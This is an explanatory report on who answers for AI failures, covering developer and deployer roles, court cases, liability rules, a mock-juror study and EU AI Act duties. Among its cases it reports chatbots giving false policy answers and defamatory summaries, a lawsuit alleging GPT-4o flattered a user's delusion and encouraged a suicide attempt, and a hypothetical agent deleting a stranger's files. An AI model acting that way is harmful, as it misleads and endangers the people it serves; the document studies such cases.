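# Assigning responsibility for AI failures and requiring red-teaming of high-impact systems

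## What an accountability loop is and who takes part in it

An accountability loop is a cycle in which a named party answers for an AI system, tests it, fixes the problems the tests find, reports failures and faces consequences that shape its next decision. Several organisations are usually involved in one AI system, and after a failure each can blame another. Courts, statutes, contracts and company rules divide responsibility among them, and some laws require them to test a system by attacking it, both before and during its use.

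Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software firm and uses it to decide on small loans. The firm trained the model on past loans to people with a monthly salary, but many of the bank's customers are self-employed plumbers, market traders and others who are paid by the job. The model treats irregular income as a sign of trouble and turns down hundreds of applicants who would have repaid. One of them, a plumber, loses a contract because she can't get the van she needed. It is unclear who should answer to her, because each party has a plausible defence. The software firm can say that it never offered the model for the self-employed. The bank can say that it bought a tested product and had no way to look inside. The loan officer who sent the letter can say that the bank's rules required him to follow the refusal on his screen.

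### What each party knows and controls

The software firm is the developer, the organisation that builds or trains the model. The bank is the deployer, which puts the system to use under its own authority. Inside the bank, the credit-systems team that runs the model day to day is the operator, and the loan officer who reads the score is a user. The plumber, who has never seen the software, is the affected person. Often another company between the developer and the deployer adapts a general model to lending. These labels vary between texts. EU law calls a developer that markets a system under its own name a "provider", while *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the bank the "user" and keeps "deployer" for the company that adapts the model.

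| Party | Knows | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data, the test results, the known weak points | The design, the documentation, later versions |
| Deployer | Its customers, its purpose, what a mistake costs | Whether to buy, where to use the model, when to switch it off |
| Operator | How the system behaves from day to day | Cut-off scores, alerts, the handling of odd cases |
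| User | The single case on the desk | Whether to question a result, if the rules allow it |
| Affected person | Her own circumstances and the harm | Very little beyond a complaint |

Most of the trouble comes from the split between developer and deployer. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funds, observe that developers know the limits of their models but not how customers will use them, while the organisations using the models know their own uses but not the limits. The bank cannot learn everything by asking its suppliers, because they keep some of what they know confidential for commercial reasons and may not realise that they have created a risk, and some risks appear only when components from several firms are used together. General-purpose models widen this gap in knowledge. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues,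 2026) points out that a company can fine-tune such a model, meaning train it further on its own examples, without knowing how the developer built it, and possibly without the developer knowing about the fine-tuning.

People who sent comments to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) disagreed about whether developers or deployers should answer for AI failures. Some wanted regulators to concentrate on deployers, because a system's effects on people depend on the setting. Others pointed to developers, who make the critical early choices and know things nobody else does. In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), NTIA held that both should answer, each according to its role, and that they should share information. Developers should tell deployers the system's intended uses, and deployers should tell developers about modifications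 and real effects. In the bank's case, the developer should have disclosed that the training data covered only salaried people, and the deployer should have reported the run of refused traders.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Deciding who is responsible for the bank's refusal to lend to the plumber involves several questions. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, separates causal responsibility (having played a part in what happened), moral responsibility (being a fit target for praise or blame) and role responsibility (the duties that come with a position). In the chapter's example, a scientist drops a tube of poison because a fly gets in her eye. She causes the deaths that follow, but few people would blame her. More people would blame her if her job included checking the tubes for cracks and she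 had not done it. At the bank, the loan officer helped to cause the refusal. The head of lending never saw the file but may still have role responsibility for the decision.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and possibly impose sanctions. The forum might be a regulator, an oversight committee or a journalist. Calling a bank "accountable" is therefore vague unless someone specifies who must answer, for what, to whom and in which circumstances. The person who answers need not be the person at fault. A law or a company may pick someone because she is senior, can explain the system, or has an employer that can afford to pay.

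Liability is narrower because it is a legal duty to compensate for harm or pay a penalty. It does not require moral blame, and plenty of blameworthy conduct creates no liability.

Duties and remedies also apply at different times. Some duties bind a company before anyone is harmed, such as those to test, keep records, supervise, or stop using a system that looks dangerous. A company that breaks one may face a fine even if every customer got the right answer. Remedies come after the harm, when a court awards damages or a regulator orders the bank to reopen its files. The plumber needs a remedy, but a duty would do more to protect the next plumber from the same harm.

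### The loop, step by step

Existing rules already contain much of the accountability loop. Reed and colleagues compared UK regulation of content platforms, data protection law, UK financial regulation and the EU's AI Act, and found the same stages of governance in all four: identify risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failure, then improve the safeguards and correct what went wrong. An accountability loop puts a named person at the start of this process and makes that person deal with the consequences of failure.

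1. Assign an owner. The bank names one person, say its head of retail lending, who must answer for the model and has the authority to change or stop it. Without her, the credit team may notice the odd refusals in March and still be looking in June for someone entitled to switch the thing off.
2. Test. Before launch and at intervals afterwards, testers try to make the model fail. Here they could submit pairs of applications that match in yearly income and differ only in when the money arrives. A bank that skips this has to wait for complaints, and a refused applicant cannot see how the model treated anyone else.
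3. Fix. The owner sends irregular earners to a human underwriter, asks the developer to retrain the model, or withdraws it for the self-employed. If she does none of these, the test has changed nothing for the applicants, and the bank can no longer say that it did not know.
4. Record. The bank writes down what it tested, what it found, what it changed and who accepted the remaining risk. Otherwise a court has to guess at all this later, and so does next year's credit team.
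5. Report. The bank tells the developer, and a regulator where the law requires it. If it keeps quiet, other banks with the same model go on refusing the same kind of people.
6. Answer for harm. The bank explains itself, reopens the files and pays where it is liable, perhaps recovering part of the money from the developer under their contract. Where nothing of the kind happens, a wrongful refusal costs the bank only some lost interest, and the budget for testing will reflect that.
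7. Revise. The owner changes the tests, the terms of purchase and the permitted uses of the model. A bank that pays and leaves everything as it was can expect to pay again.

The attack in the testing step is a form of red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm so that someone can fix the weaknesses. Laws that require red-teaming usually do so only for high-impact systems, which are AI systems that the law subjects to stricter duties because of their use or capability (the EU's nearest term is "high-risk").

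The steps can also work against each other. Reed and colleagues note that a firm that barely monitors its system can plausibly plead ignorance, whereas a firm that monitors carefully loses that excuse and produces evidence against itself. A bank's lawyers might rationally prefer that the bank keep few records. So a loop needs some rule that leaves firms worse off if they don't monitor their systems than if they do.

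### Why AI strains ordinary responsibility

A bank with a badly designed paper form would need much the same loop. AI makes several parts of it harder.

One difficulty is the number of contributors. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how the problem of "many hands" erodes accountability in computing. No one person at a software company makes all the decisions, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later updated the analysis for machine learning. One group defines the task and picks the data, others choose a type of model and train many versions of it, and another group monitors the chosen version in use. Any of them may start from a pre-trained model that many people built. A bias against people with irregular incomes could enter with the data and then grow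 when the developer keeps the version with the best average score.

When many people contribute to a failure, those responsible are hard to identify, but they still exist. The 2025 handbook chapter illustrates this with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Several people were responsible, and the hard part was working out how much responsibility each bore. Cooper and colleagues are similarly hopeful about pre-trained models, and regard tracing harm through them as a technical problem that people can work on. A named owner and a decent record would remove much of the difficulty of assigning responsibility.

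In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias described a problem that better records would not remove. He argues that the operating manual normally determines who is responsible. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns the house down in ordinary use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode. Neither case covers a machine that learns. Matthias imagines a lift that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive for half an hour, at great expense. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the lift had changed its own settings after delivery, and nobody in the building had told it to do this. The responsibility gap consists of cases like this, where no person controls the machine well enough to be fairly held responsible.

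A credit model that the developer trains once and then freezes is a weaker example because it does not keep learning at the bank, although nobody wrote its rules. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. The bank wanted a model that recognises people who will repay, but the developer specified one that reproduces the pattern in old loans. AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as giving answers, are closer to the lift example because, in the terms that Reed and colleagues use, the human keeps "goal autonomy" and the agent gets "solution autonomy". For example, an agent told to clear the loan backlog by Friday chooses how to do it.

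It is also hard to tie a particular harm to a particular decision, because every statistical model makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. As long as it performs as promised, its developers can describe each wrong diagnosis as one of the errors they announced in advance. The bank can explain its refusal of the plumber the same way. That refusal looks unfair only when compared with several hundred others, which she cannot see, and even then it is unclear whether the bank owes its explanation to her or to the self-employed as a group.

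### A gap in blame need not be a gap in liability

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which is the weak point of the argument when applied to law. Burton and colleagues distinguish a responsibility gap, where nobody deserves the blame, from a liability gap, where the victims have to bear the loss themselves. The law can close a liability gap without settling who, if anyone, is to blame.

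*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) lists ways to compensate victims: strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness; vicarious liability, which makes one person pay for another's wrongs; or a social insurance fund. Punishment is harder to justify, because Danaher thinks people deserve it only for intention, recklessness or gross negligence. A reasonably careful developer therefore does not deserve punishment, even if the victims want someone to blame.

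In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a statement concluding that existing law can largely cope with AI harms, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). But two of Danaher's remedies are mostly unavailable in England. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what the system itself does, although an employer can be for an employee who misuses it. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that strict product liability currently covers AI inside physical products, which probably excludes a lending model that is pure software. Whittaker, who sat on the statement's expert group, describes contract and negligence as the main remaining routes. The likelier defendants there are careless users of AI and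 developers of narrow applications. The developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee, so liability may well fall on a company that knows rather little about the underlying model.

The gap in blame may also be smaller than Matthias thought. The handbook chapter compares the user of an autonomous system to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and hits a cyclist. The driver had no control at that moment, but knew the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, a bank that automates lending knows it will turn away some good customers, even though it cannot know which ones. The chapter concedes that a gap remains where nobody could or should have foreseen the consequences. This seems the right place to draw the line, and it gives another reason to test systems, since a test can reveal failures that nobody would otherwise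 have foreseen. Regulators have rejected the defence that no human made the decision. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority tried it after its scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for doing so.

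Making someone pay for an AI failure doesn't ensure that anyone finds its cause. The bank could insure itself against wrongful refusals and pay every claim promptly without ever learning why its model wrongly refuses plumbers. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that people who can legitimately escape blame have less reason to work at safety. They also warn against "legal solutionism", the hope that new liability rules will be enough without any change in how people behave.

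## How courts find fault and divide damages

The plumber whom the bank turned away using its credit model has no contract to rely on. To get any money, she has to bring a type of claim that courts recognise, and each type requires her to prove different things. People in her position mostly rely on negligence, product liability, or rules that make a company liable for what someone or something did on its behalf. Their lawyers often plead several together.

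### Negligence

A person who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable party in its position would have done, that the breach caused her loss, and that the loss was foreseeable. She must also have suffered actual damage, so a careless firm owes no compensation if it harms no one.

Courts usually test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened anyway if the defendant had taken care, which is known as the "but for" test. To help show breach, the plumber could argue that a reasonable bank would have tried the model on people with irregular incomes before launch. She would still have to show that a properly tested model would have approved her loan, which is hard if her application was borderline. Duty might be even harder to establish, because her loss is purely financial. English and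 American courts are reluctant to impose liability in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility towards the victim.

A claim cleared all these hurdles in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small case that British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot on the airline's website said that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the site ruled this out, and the airline refused to refund the difference. The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence that covers careless statements and does allow recovery of financial loss. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate,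 and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The tribunal awarded about 650 Canadian dollars plus interest and fees, and the airline said it would comply.

The case became famous for the defence that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In *AI and Liability*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) presents this as the airline's argument, though the words are the tribunal's summary of it. The tribunal answered that the chatbot is just part of the airline's website, and the airline is responsible for all of it. Schneier sees the decision as a potential precedent for a general duty of care over company chatbots, but it is formally a weak one because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts.

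Negligence helps a victim only if the defendant failed to take a reasonable precaution. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate for AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders. A company might test and supervise its agent properly, see it delete a stranger's files anyway, and owe the stranger nothing. Careful drivers also owe nothing for unavoidable accidents, so this objection isn't fatal, but it becomes more serious if such accidents are frequent.

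### Product defect

Under strict product liability, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. To decide whether a design was defective, American courts mainly ask either whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the risks of the design outweighed its benefits when a safer design was feasible. A failure-to-warn claim concerns a danger that the maker knew about or could have discovered, that users would not expect, and that an adequate warning would have helped them avoid. In practice, failure-to-warn claims resemble negligence claims because they depend so heavily on what the maker knew.

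Product liability law applies only to products, and it was long unclear whether a chatbot is one. The leading American ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the companion chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, let most of her claims go ahead. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in its conversations. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

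This was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, where the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the distinction between an app's design and its words. That distinction could be difficult to draw, because a chatbot's flattery consists of words but results from how the developer trained it.

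Lawyers for people who say chatbots harmed them now frame as much of their case as possible in terms of design. One example is the complaint that Tech Justice Law and another legal organisation prepared for Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder. Lines alleges that OpenAI's GPT-4o spent weeks in early 2025 confirming his delusion that he was Jesus Christ and then encouraged him in a suicide attempt, which he survived. He pleads the same facts as a design defect and as a failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. He complains of design features including replies that mirrored his mood, declarations of lasting attachment, and closing questions that kept him talking. He also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week. If proved, that would matter mostly to the negligence claims, because strict liability for a defective design doesn't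 depend on how long the maker tested it.

The claims that states have brought are also allegations. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

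### Answering for what a system did

Negligence and product claims concern how people designed, tested or warned about a system before the harm. Another approach is to treat the harmful act itself as the company's act.

The AI system cannot be the defendant. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not. Wherever lawmakers or courts have decided the matter, AI systems are objects. When an object does damage, the law either traces responsibility to some subject or treats the event as an act of God. An "AI agent" is therefore not a legal agent, which is a person who acts for another person (the principal) with that person's authority.

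In *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged agent is a company, Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it without success, and alleges that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday answered that it had never been his employer. But the federal discrimination statutes count an employer's agents as employers, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, held that Workday could be such an agent. Mobley alleged that employers had handed a traditional part of hiring, rejecting candidates, to Workday's software. One rejection had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which made it plausible that no human had read the application.

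On this reasoning, the maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable, because a spreadsheet only sorts applicants by criteria the employer typed in. A vendor whose model makes the recommendation is more likely to be liable. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join. Workday denies discriminating, and neither order decided whether it had.

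Agency law normally holds the principal liable for what the agent does. *Mobley* is unusual because it also allows a claim against the supplier, which would otherwise have no legal relationship with the applicant.

German judges have taken a more direct approach and treated an AI system's statements as those of the company that offers it. Two related Munich publishers objected to an AI Overview, the machine-written summary that Google shows with search results. It appeared when someone searched for a company name with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. The summary said the publisher had a reputation for dubious practices and linked both publishers to unrelated firms. On 28 May 2026, Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these statements.

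The case depended on German law's distinction between direct and indirect interferers, which *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) sets out. A "direct interferer" has itself caused the violation. A search engine that merely lists other people's pages is an "indirect interferer", which has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. A claimant does not have to prove fault to get an injunction against either.

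The Munich judges put Google in the direct category because the overview organised its material under its own headings, advised readers what to do, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google alone controlled the algorithms, and it could compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone. The judges also pointed out that the publishers would otherwise have a gap in their protection, because they could not sue the linked websites over statements those websites had never made.

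Google objected that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared the overview to a front page, whose publisher is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. They added that a summary would be little use if users had to check all of it.

The ruling is narrower than some commentary suggests. It grants an interim injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but awards no damages. The judges also considered whether Google might have a duty to check a statement only after a complaint, but they did not need to decide. The publishers had complained in February, by email and through Google's form, and Google had not checked the text against its sources. A company that corrected an overview promptly might have a better defence. The ruling was not yet final in June, when Google told the press that it would appeal, according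 to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026).

Vetrugno sees the German courts converging. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted such liability in principle on competition grounds, and a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a statement a chatbot had made up. In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm reached a similar result under unfair-competition law. It gave leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, whose ruling would carry far more weight than these. In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has a suit pending in Ontario after an AI Overview falsely identified him as a sex offender.

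Schneier would generalise the principle by having the law treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. He argues that a company is liable for inaccuracies written by its human staff, so exempting AI would give it a reason to replace them with software that can make the same mistakes without making it liable. This is a good argument for making the deployer answerable to the public, but it does not settle who should bear the final cost when the deployer bought a faulty system from someone else.

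### The English position

English courts have had little chance to rule on any of this. The nearest thing to guidance is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement, published in final form on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues), deals only with unintended harm. It is not law, but Whittaker notes that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

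The drafters expect contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain, with negligence as the main fallback. A radiologist owes the patient a duty of care whether or not she uses AI to read the scan. The developer of the scanning tool may owe one too, if it knew or should have known that the tool makes errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. Developers of general-purpose models are much less exposed to liability. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes application developers as a "squeezed middle" because their customers want protection from them, and they may not be able to get the same protection from the model's developer.

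Two points in the statement surprised commentators. A professional may be negligent for not using AI where a competent colleague would have used it, for example to find a cancer. A developer that issues updates to address risks may also be more likely to have taken on a duty of care, which seems to punish developers for fixing faults. A&O Shearman answer that withholding an update would be riskier for the developer, because the failure could itself be a breach and would make injuries more likely. That seems right for known dangers but is less reassuring for minor faults, where a cautious lawyer might still advise against an update.

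On causation, the drafters accept that the opacity of AI will make some claims hard to prove, and they describe several ways round the problem:

- Experts can rerun a system with different inputs or safeguards to see whether the result changes.
- A court can draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records created the uncertainty.
- Where several breaches contributed to one harm, and none was necessary or sufficient alone, it may be enough that the defendant's breach "materially contributed" to the damage. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) identifies this as an addition to the final text.

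The final text also narrows the gap left by the rule that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. Some duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, are "non-delegable", which means that a party remains responsible for them even if it hands the work to someone else. An NHS trust could therefore be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool it bought from outside, even if it took every reasonable precaution, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

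English law, as the taskforce describes it, would probably reach the same result as *Moffatt* on chatbots. A court is likely to treat a chatbot's statement as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. A clear label and a warning that nobody has reviewed the output make this less likely, though Google's "Overview with AI" label did not help it in Munich. Defamation has a separate test, which is whether a party took part in or authorised the publication. A business that deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public is more likely to meet that test, and AI Overviews seem to fit that description.

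Developers will rarely be liable when someone else misuses their model. Pinsent Masons quote the view that "the more general purpose the AI in question, the more extreme the circumstances" would need to be for the developer to be liable. The taskforce compares developers to knife makers, who know that some customers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubt the comparison because misuse of a powerful model could cause far more damage than any knife.

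Strict product liability adds little in England for now, since it probably doesn't apply to standalone software. The relevant Act covers electricity, but Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) notes the taskforce's view that an AI system is not electricity merely because its outputs travel as electrical signals.

### Dividing the damages

When several parties are at fault, an American jury usually assigns each a percentage of the fault, and state law then determines how much each owes based on those percentages. *Benavides v. Tesla* shows how this works when a driver and a manufacturer are both at fault.

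In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs claimed that Autopilot was defectively designed and that Tesla had not given adequate warnings. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent at fault and McGee 67 per cent. It valued the losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

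Tesla appealed. In July 2026, while the appeal was still pending, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 that relays a report by the car site Electrek. Three times Tesla's own share of the compensatory award is about $129 million, so a cap at that level would cut the total from roughly $243 million to $172 million.

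Tesla owed a third of the compensatory damages because Florida generally uses several liability. Other rules would give quite different results. Suppose an AI system causes a loss of $1 million, and a jury finds the victim 10 per cent at fault, the deployer 60 per cent and the developer 30 per cent. Under comparative negligence, which most American states use in some form, the court first deducts the victim's 10 per cent, leaving $900,000. How much the victim recovers from each defendant then depends on the rule for dividing liability between them and on whether the deployer can pay.

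| Rule | The most the developer pays | Victim receives if both can pay | Victim receives if the deployer is insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $300,000 | $900,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant with 51% or more of the fault | $300,000 | $900,000 | $300,000 |
| Several liability, with an insolvent party's share divided among the rest | $750,000 | $900,000 | $750,000 |
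| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim bears the risk that one of them is bankrupt. Joint and several liability moves this risk to the other defendants. The victim can collect the whole $900,000 from the developer. The developer can then claim $600,000 back from the deployer, but may recover little of it because the deployer is insolvent.

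The rule that spreads the insolvent party's share is a compromise. It divides the missing $600,000 between the victim and the developer in proportion to their fault, 10 to 30. The victim absorbs a quarter, or $150,000, and the developer absorbs the other $450,000 on top of its original $300,000.

Under contributory negligence, the harshest rule, a victim with any share of the fault gets nothing. Only a few American jurisdictions keep it, including Maryland and Virginia. In England, the same phrase refers to a rule that only reduces the award. The taskforce's example is a driver who follows an AI system's route despite knowing that it leads through serious hazards that another route would avoid.

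When liability depends on a threshold, a small difference in a defendant's share of fault can greatly change how much it owes. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which the jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer. Neither share reached the 60 per cent that triggers joint and several liability in that state. But the employer was liable for its employee's fault, so the court added the two shares, and the total of 64 per cent passed the threshold. If the jury had assigned the 19 per cent to an AI system instead, the court would have had no employee's share to add.

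A contract between the developer and the deployer can change who ultimately bears the loss. For example, one may agree to indemnify the other, which means covering its liability. The contract does not normally reduce what the victim can claim from either of them.

### Where jurors put the machine's share

Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to blame that people would like to place on the AI system itself. Real verdicts cannot show this, because verdict forms never list an AI system. In their experiment, published in November 2026, 199 Americans acted as mock jurors. Each read two of four short cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and an AI agent that deleted a company's data.

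The participants divided the fault three times. They first split it among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. After the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person, they split it among the other three. Finally, they learned the legal rules for turning fault into money and split it again while an on-screen calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

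Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) blamed the AI system in at least one case. They did so most often in the manuscript and data-loss cases, where the researchers had given the deployer some part in causing the harm. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they use were only slightly more inclined to blame one (correlations of about 0.1).

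Three participants who began with identical figures for the leaked manuscript show what could happen next.

| Division of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Afterwards: the deployer takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Afterwards: everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
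| Afterwards: the victim and user take more, the deployer less | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Under comparative negligence, the last of these divisions would cut the victim's award on a $1 million loss from $900,000 to $750,000, even though nobody had learned anything new about what the victim did.

The researchers call this "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. If the deployer should take over all of the machine's fault, blame leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of 97 answers (73 per cent). If everyone's share should grow in proportion, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27 per cent). A juror might reasonably reject the higher figure's assumption that the deployer owes the machine's whole share. American courts usually scale shares in proportion when a party cannot pay, so the lower figure is probably the fairer measure. Even by that measure, the victim or the user bore more fault than proportional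 scaling would explain in about a quarter of the answers.

Learning the legal rule had little effect on how participants divided fault. The researchers had expected some jurors to adjust their findings to help the victim, for example by raising a deployer's share of fault from 50 to 51 per cent to make it liable for all the damages. They tested four rules with such a threshold, and none had a statistically significant effect alone. Together, the four rules raised the proportion of findings on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold after the participant learned of it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned only rules without a threshold.

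The participants whose figures crossed the threshold did not mention the money. One lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, which saved the claim, and repeated the earlier reasons almost word for word. Another raised the deployer's share from 10 to exactly 51 per cent, assuming it had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though the case mentioned no such promise.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the result on legal rules. The participants read a paragraph or so about each case and answered an online survey, while real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. Many of the participants' answers were also far from the thresholds where a small change in fault sharply changes the damages. For contributory negligence, only 23 per cent put the victim's fault in the low range where a juror would be tempted to reduce it to zero. An earlier study of real verdicts,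 by Best and Donohue, found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50 per cent in states where this would end the claim. That comparison was observational, so the states may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that some jurors respond to the legal consequences.

The experiment also treats the developer and the deployer as one party, because two companies can settle their shares by contract. It therefore cannot show how jurors would divide fault between the two, which the worked example sets at 60 and 30 per cent.

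Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI, so that a victim could collect from the deployer when the user has no money. This would address blame that shifts to the user, provided that the jury finds the deployer at least partly at fault. It would not help in the 23 answers where blame shifted only to the victim, because courts subtract the victim's share from the award before dividing the rest.

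## How statutes assign duties and liability along the supply chain

Legislatures can decide who is responsible for an AI failure before any harm occurs, while courts decide case by case afterward. A statute can name the party that must check or supervise a system, or the party that must pay if it hurts somebody. In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for companies that supply and use AI, and a separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, gives injured people a claim for compensation. American states have mostly made smaller changes to the lawsuits people could already bring.

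### What providers and deployers must do in the EU

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment and assessing creditworthiness, so the model that turned down the plumber would count as high-risk. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. The duties will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028.

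The provider, usually the developer, has the longer list of duties, which *Article 16* on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out. It must make the system meet the Act's technical requirements for risk management, training data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, it must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against those requirements, then sign a declaration, affix the CE mark and register the system. It must also correct the system if it later turns out not to comply. For hiring and credit systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the first outside review may come only after something has gone wrong.

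The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that they are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. If it has reason to think that the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the regulator and stop using the system. It must also tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps to make decisions about them. Banks can satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law.

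Under these rules, the software firm in the plumber's case would have had to ask whether its training data represented self-employed borrowers. The bank would have had to tell her it was using AI, but neither duty would have gotten her any money.

Providers must also examine high-risk systems for bias, but deployers need not. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, now lets deployers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, under strict conditions, but the same article states that it does not oblige them to do so.

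### How a deployer becomes a provider

A company can take on the provider's duties without having built anything. The European Commission's text of *Article 25* gives three ways in which this happens:

- The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The article leaves room for a contract that allocates the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which broadly means a change that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance.
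- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

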